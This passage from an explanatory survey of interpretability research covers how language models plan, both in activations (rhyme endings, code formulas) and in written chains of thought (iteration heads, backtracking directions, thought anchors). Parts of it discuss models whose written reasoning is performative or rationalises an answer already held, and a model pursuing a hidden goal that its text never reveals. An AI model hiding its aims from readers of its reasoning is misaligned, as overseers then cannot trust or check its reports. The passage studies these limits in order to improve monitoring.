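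*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* tested the carrot couplet on Gemma-2-2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The paper's test found no planning at any point in the line. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step, where the sound of "grab it" and the idea of compulsion in "had to" seem to have combined to select the word.

The same model does plan in some programming problems. Of 60 problems that its instruction-tuned version solved, the paper classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left the other 36 unclassified. In one of the 13, the model had to calculate tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid. The formula is

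n(n + 1)(n + 2) / 6

When the model was about to write the first bracket, a feature for the "2" near the end was already active. Suppressing that feature made the model write a different method instead of the formula, and that method gave wrong answers.

The base model, which had no instruction tuning, had the same plan but also a competing one for a minus sign, and it wrote the wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign, it wrote the right one. In another problem, the base model planned for "max" and failed, whereas the tuned model planned for "sort". These cases suggest that instruction tuning can help a model choose among plans it can already form.

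The base model solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. The tuned model's perfect score isn't a fair comparison, because the researchers selected problems that it solved. The advantage of tuning also depends on the task. Hanna and Ameisen found that tuned Qwen models were much better than base models at choosing "is" but slightly worse at choosing "an". Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of rhyme planning after instruction tuning.

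### Why the results differ

Planning generally improves with size within a model family, but size explains little of the difference between families. Gemma2 9B responds to steering at the line break, while Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B do not. The handoff also doesn't appear gradually in Gemma-3, since replacing the line break had no effect at 12 billion parameters. Ma and Rui leave open whether Gemma-3-27B's architecture or its training is responsible. Nanda couldn't reproduce the planned-rhyme result on Qwen 3.6 27B, possibly because Qwen models keep the rhyme at the last word.

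The minimum model size for planning depends on what counts as success. Maar and colleagues report planning in models as small as 1 billion parameters, partly because steering at the question mark changed the choice between "a" and "an" in answers such as "an elephant" and "a whale". Hanna and Ameisen tested whether models chose correctly without steering, and found that they did so reliably only at 14 billion parameters.

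The steering vector may also contain more than the planned noun. Questions about elephants and questions about whales lead to different articles ("an" and "a") as well as different nouns, so the average difference between them could include a direct signal for "an". Steering with averages doesn't address this problem, unlike the Qwen experiment, which held other features fixed.

Methods that use features may instead change too little. Hanna and Ameisen's rule for finding rhyme features missed a fair number of them, which could be one reason their steering succeeded only 40% of the time. Replacing a whole activation avoids this problem, but it can't show whether the model has chosen a particular word or only a sound. To test that, researchers would need to repeat the Claude experiment on a model like Gemma-3-27B, suppressing one candidate word and checking whether the line changes to suit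 another.

Planning also depends on the task. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that models learn to plan separately for each kind of problem, starting where planning most improves their predictions. Models would then learn to plan for articles such as "an" before couplets, which are much rarer in ordinary text. In Gemma2 9B, the heads that carry the rhyme contribute little to answering questions, which fits this view.

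They also suggest that ordinary training may weaken the incentive to plan. When a model learns to predict "accountant", the text already contains "an", so the model never has to continue from a wrong article that it chose itself. Reinforcement learning, in which a model continues from its own output, might encourage more planning, but none of these experiments tested this.

### How far the plans reach

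The plans in these experiments are short. The planned word "accountant" affects the word immediately before it. In the carrot couplet, "rabbit" is active about six tokens before the model writes it, and the distance was similar in the couplets Ma and Rui studied.

Each plan also contains very little, and may be only a word, a concept or a sound. Claude represented the ending "rabbit", which influenced its choice of words as the line progressed, but there is no sign that it had stored "hunger", "like" and "starving" as steps on the way. By comparison, the Sokoban agents represented a whole route of moves and pushes, and Leela represented a follow-up move that depended on the opponent's reply.

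Both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, so Claude had two possible endings available at once. Choosing between endings is closer to what people usually mean by planning, but Lindsey and colleagues didn't show that the model worked out a line for each and compared them. It may just have picked the word with stronger support from the first line.

With these methods, researchers also need a particular word to look for, and a model pursuing a hidden goal might never write a word that gives it away. Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting instead from a direction in the activations that represents a broader action, such as refusing a request, and tracing what caused it. They didn't try this, because Qwen models of up to 14 billion parameters struggle with complex planning tasks.

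## Multi-step procedures carried through written reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning, each token becomes input to the next forward pass. The same circuit can then run again on its earlier result, so the number of layers no longer limits how many steps a procedure can have.

### One step per written token

A lamp is off (0) at first. Each entry in a list records whether someone pressed the lamp's switch (1) or left it alone (0). After the list 1 0 1 1, is the lamp on?

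To answer in one pass, a model could update the lamp's state once per layer, which takes four layers, or combine the entries in pairs, which takes two. With either method, a long enough list needs more layers than the model has.

If the model writes the lamp's state after each entry, every pass has only one update to make:

| Forward pass | Last state | Next entry | Model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
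| 1 | 0 (start) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In general, s_t = F(s_(t−1), x_t), where s is the state, x is the list entry and F is the update rule. The previous state is easy to find because the model has just written it, but the next entry is harder because its position in the list changes with every pass.

### Iteration heads

Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, worked out how a two-layer transformer could do this, then found the same circuit in small trained models. In the lamp example, let the list occupy positions 1 to 4 and an end marker position 5, with the written states from position 6 onwards. To write the third state, the model works at position 7, which holds the second state:

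1. The attention head in layer 1 attends to the end marker and copies its position, 5.
2. The MLP in layer 1 computes 7 − 5 + 1 = 3.
3. The head in layer 2 attends to position 3 and copies the entry there, which is 1.
4. The MLP in layer 2 combines that entry with the last state, also 1, and produces 0.

On the next pass, the same weights compute 8 − 5 + 1 = 4 and fetch the fourth entry. Cabannes and colleagues call this mechanism an iteration head. Accuracy fell almost to chance when they blocked attention to the end marker or to the correct entry, but stayed perfect when they blocked all other attention.

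The circuit recurs across tasks as well as across tokens, and only the update rule depends on the task. The team trained a model to copy lists, then retrained just its second MLP on the lamp task. The model reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 20 epochs (passes through the training data). In another experiment, the team first trained models for 200 epochs on a different update rule, which multiplied the state by the entry, added 1 and took the remainder after division by 11. These models then learned the lamp task in fewer than 100 further epochs, compared with about 1,000 for models trained on that task alone.

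Training doesn't always produce this circuit. In some models with small activation vectors, the second head attended only to every other entry, apparently because the first layer had already copied each entry to its neighbour. The lamp task can also be solved with a shortcut, by counting the presses and checking whether the total is odd. Even a one-layer model, which has too few layers for an iteration head, learned to write the correct states, so correct written steps don't show how a model produced them.

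### When the model uses what it wrote

Counting doesn't work if the order of the steps matters. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) trained models similar to GPT-2 on such a task. The state is one of 60 arrangements of five objects, and each entry rearranges them. Using activation patching, they found nearly the same components at every written step. The first MLP encodes the next entry, attention heads carry it to the last written state, and late MLPs combine the two.

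There are 60 × 60 = 3,600 combinations of state and move, and 60 of these lead to each new state. The researchers could match 90% of the neurons in the last MLP to a particular resulting state. Each of these neurons tended to respond to the different combinations that led to its state.

To test whether the model relies on the text it writes, the team inserted wrong states into that text. Errors in older states had almost no effect, but an error in the most recent state cut accuracy to 1.7%. The model was therefore continuing from the state it had just written rather than recomputing the answer from the list.

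This dependence on the text can change with training. After the team trained a model on examples with such errors, its accuracy when the last written state was wrong rose to 89.6%. They suggest that the model retrieves the correct state from activations at the previous step. It might instead recompute that state from the correct one written before it. In either case, a reader who followed the written states would misunderstand how the model reached the next one.

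Models that write out their steps can still fail on procedures longer than those they were trained on. Models trained on sequences of up to 20 moves got 99% of 20-move sequences right, but only 24% of 24-move sequences and none of the 30-move sequences, even though each written step still took only one forward pass.

Extra tokens can also help when their wording carries no information. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes models that solved complex tasks while writing only dots. Each dot gives the model another position where it can compute in parallel. But identical dots can't carry a result from the last layer back to the first, so they don't extend a chain of steps the way written states do.

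A model can extend its chain of reasoning without readable text by feeding a vector back as input in place of a word. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) studies two-layer models that solve graph problems this way. In one test, the researchers kept one of these vectors, replaced all the earlier ones with noise and let the model recompute the rest. The model could regenerate the chain from the one intact vector, and destroying that vector broke the chain.

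### Directions that trigger backtracking

Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. They often backtrack, abandoning one approach for another, sometimes after writing "Wait". In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a large open reasoning model, meaning that the small models were trained to imitate its output. On 100 tasks, five distilled models averaged 27.6 sentences per response, compared with 14.4 for five ordinary models. The distilled models also devoted a larger share of their sentences to backtracking and expressing uncertainty.

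The team had GPT-4o label these behaviours in 500 chains of thought. For each behaviour, they calculated a direction by subtracting the overall average activation from the average during the behaviour. They included the token just before the behaviour began, to capture when the model switches to it. They then tested the directions on 50 new tasks in three models. Adding the backtracking direction made the models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less. Directions for uncertainty and for testing examples worked similarly. The experiment measured how often each behaviour appeared, so it doesn't show whether the extra backtracking helped the models reason.

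A model may have such a direction before it learns to backtrack. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave the base model Llama-3.1-8B text written by a reasoning model fine-tuned from it. They calculated a direction from the base model's activations 8 to 13 tokens before each time the text backtracked. Adding this direction to the reasoning model's activations made it backtrack about as much as adding a direction calculated from its own activations did. Adding it to the base model's activations had no such effect.

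The base model therefore already represented something relevant, and fine-tuning seems to have connected it to backtracking. The direction didn't simply raise the score of "wait". It can't be the whole mechanism, because it was active through much of the text and the model sometimes backtracked without it. Ward and colleagues studied only this one pair of models.

### What reasoning models learn

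If a base model already has the skills for reasoning, training may mainly teach it when to use them. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) tested this by building hybrids of base and reasoning models. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with only 5 to 15 features to sort the reasoning model's sentences into categories. For each category, they trained a direction to bring out the same behaviour in the base model.

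In the hybrid, the base model writes the text. Whenever the reasoning model would choose a different next token, its activations determine which direction to add to the base model. The score is the share of the accuracy gap between the two models that the hybrid closes.

For one base model, Qwen2.5-32B, the results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, were:

| How the reasoning model was trained | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Gap recovered |
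|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its own answers | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
| Imitating DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% |

Across three maths benchmarks, recovery averaged about 76% for four models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for four distilled models. The hybrids for the reinforcement-learning models steered only about 5–12% of tokens. The choice of skill matters, since choosing the skill category at random lowered recovery to 20–28% in the two pairs tested.

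This is good evidence that these base models could already carry out most of the steps that reinforcement learning made useful. But the hybrid still depends on the reasoning model for timing, and its steering strength is also set by training on that model's next tokens. All four models trained by reinforcement learning came from the Open-Reasoner-Zero family.

Distillation may teach new skills, or the trained directions may not have captured skills the base models already had. For the Llama pair that Ward and colleagues studied, the hybrid closed almost none of the gap, which fits their finding that the base model doesn't backtrack even when the relevant direction is added.

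### Sentences that change the answer

A chain of thought can contain hundreds of sentences, and many make little difference to the answer. To find the ones that matter, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, restarted a model 100 times just before a sentence and 100 times just after it. From the first set, they kept only continuations whose next sentence differed in meaning from the original. They then measured how far the two sets of final answers diverged:

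importance = Σ_a p(a without) ln [p(a without) / p(a with)]

Here a runs over the possible answers, and "with" and "without" refer to the sentence. Suppose the model answers "19" in 80% of continuations with the sentence and 30% without it, and "20" in the rest. The importance is

0.3 ln(0.3 / 0.8) + 0.7 ln(0.7 / 0.2) ≈ 0.58

A sentence that doesn't affect the answers scores zero.

The team applied this to a 14-billion-parameter distilled model on ten maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They studied one correct and one incorrect chain for each problem. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including backtracking, generally mattered more than calculations.

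An older method stops the model after each sentence and forces it to answer. Calculations mattered most by that measure, but it undervalues sentences that set up a calculation, because the model can't answer correctly until it has done the calculation.

In one problem, a model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20, and was on course to give that answer. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. In its thirteenth sentence, the model began converting the number to decimal instead, and the proportion of continuations that reached 19 rose sharply. When forced to answer at that point, the model was still wrong. The sentence works as a written plan because it sets a goal, finding the decimal value, and leads the model to do the calculations needed to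 reach it.

Bogdan and colleagues also found "receiver heads", which concentrate attention from later text on a few earlier sentences, most often ones about plans, doubts or checks. Disabling receiver heads reduced accuracy more than disabling random heads. However, the attention a sentence received was only weakly correlated (0.22) with its measured effect on later sentences, and depended partly on its position in the chain.

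To trace direct links between sentences, the paper blocks all attention to one sentence and measures how the predictions in later sentences change. In the binary problem, the sentence that introduced the recheck of "20" affected two later sentences, one that stated the conflict with "19" and one that explained the mistake. The paper tentatively calls this a circuit in the chain of thought, with sentences as its nodes. Blocking attention can create unnatural activations, but in 19 of the 20 chains the results agreed at least slightly with those from resampling.

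*How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) reports a related pattern in correct GSM8K solutions, where models' attention moves forward through the earlier reasoning as they write the answer. We would expect this if the models used the reasoning step by step, but attention alone can't establish that they do.

### Reasoning written after the answer is settled

Sometimes a model has its answer before it writes most of the reasoning. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for such cases in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. They used three ways to predict a model's final choice on multiple-choice questions from an unfinished chain of thought:

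- a probe that combined activations from all the text so far
- forcing the model to answer immediately
- asking another language model whether the text had indicated an answer yet, and if so, which one.

On MMLU-Redux, where most questions test recall, the probe and forced answers were accurate from the start, while the outside reader matched their accuracy later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

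The researchers summarised this by comparing how quickly the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between the slopes was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, so easy and hard questions differed less.

When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, a probe's confidence in one option was over 90% from the start. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative. It need not be an attempt to deceive, since training that rewards correct answers does little to encourage a model to reveal an early conclusion or to be brief.

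Forced answers showed the same pattern without a probe, which makes it less likely that the probe had only learned which answer a question suggests before the model settled on one. On MMLU-Redux, stopping DeepSeek-R1 at 95% confidence and using the probe's answer saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the model's original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% of the tokens and also kept 97%. Even on harder questions, much of the text may come after the model has enough information to answer.

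Backtracking is a better sign of real uncertainty, but not a reliable one. According to the abstract of *Reasoning Theater*, backtracking and sudden realisations occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's confidence. But in the detailed results for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, they still made up 2.0% of steps in chains where the probe's confidence never fell below 90%, compared with 4.5% in the other chains. They also didn't consistently come before or after changes in the probe's confidence.

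*Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) gives more evidence that reasoning can come after an answer. In experiments that varied the prompt's contents, performance depended more on whether the final answer was visible than on the reasoning steps. The paper suggests that models often rationalise an answer they already have, although its evidence comes mainly from one dataset.

### Plans in text, in activations or in both

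To find out where a model holds a plan, researchers can change the text and the activations separately:

| Where the plan is | What to change | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Replace the planning sentence and let the model continue | Later steps follow the new sentence |
| Activations | Keep the text and replace the representation of the goal | The model prepares for and reaches the new goal |
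| Both | Make each change separately | Each one alters part of what follows |

The decision to convert 66666 to decimal was a plan written in text, while the plan to end a line of verse with "rabbit" was held in activations. The two kinds of plan can work together if a written sentence sets the overall approach and activations prepare the next few words. Hanna and Ameisen's two conditions for planning still apply to the part carried out in activations.

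Researchers disagree about how much models plan without writing the plan down. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) used probes and concluded that activations mainly support the next steps of reasoning rather than the whole sequence. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that activations often carry a decisive part of the computation before it appears in the text. Both could be right, since Boppana and colleagues found early answers mainly on easy questions, and an early answer doesn't require a plan for the steps that follow.

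Comparing different written reasoning after the same prompt would help to isolate what the reasoning contributes. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) uses this design for AI agents. It holds the full history of events fixed and uses tasks where researchers can check the agent's actions against its environment.

Written reasoning is likely to reveal more about a model's intentions when the model can't do the task without writing out the steps. If the model can do the task without them, the text may leave out an aim that the model already holds in its activations.
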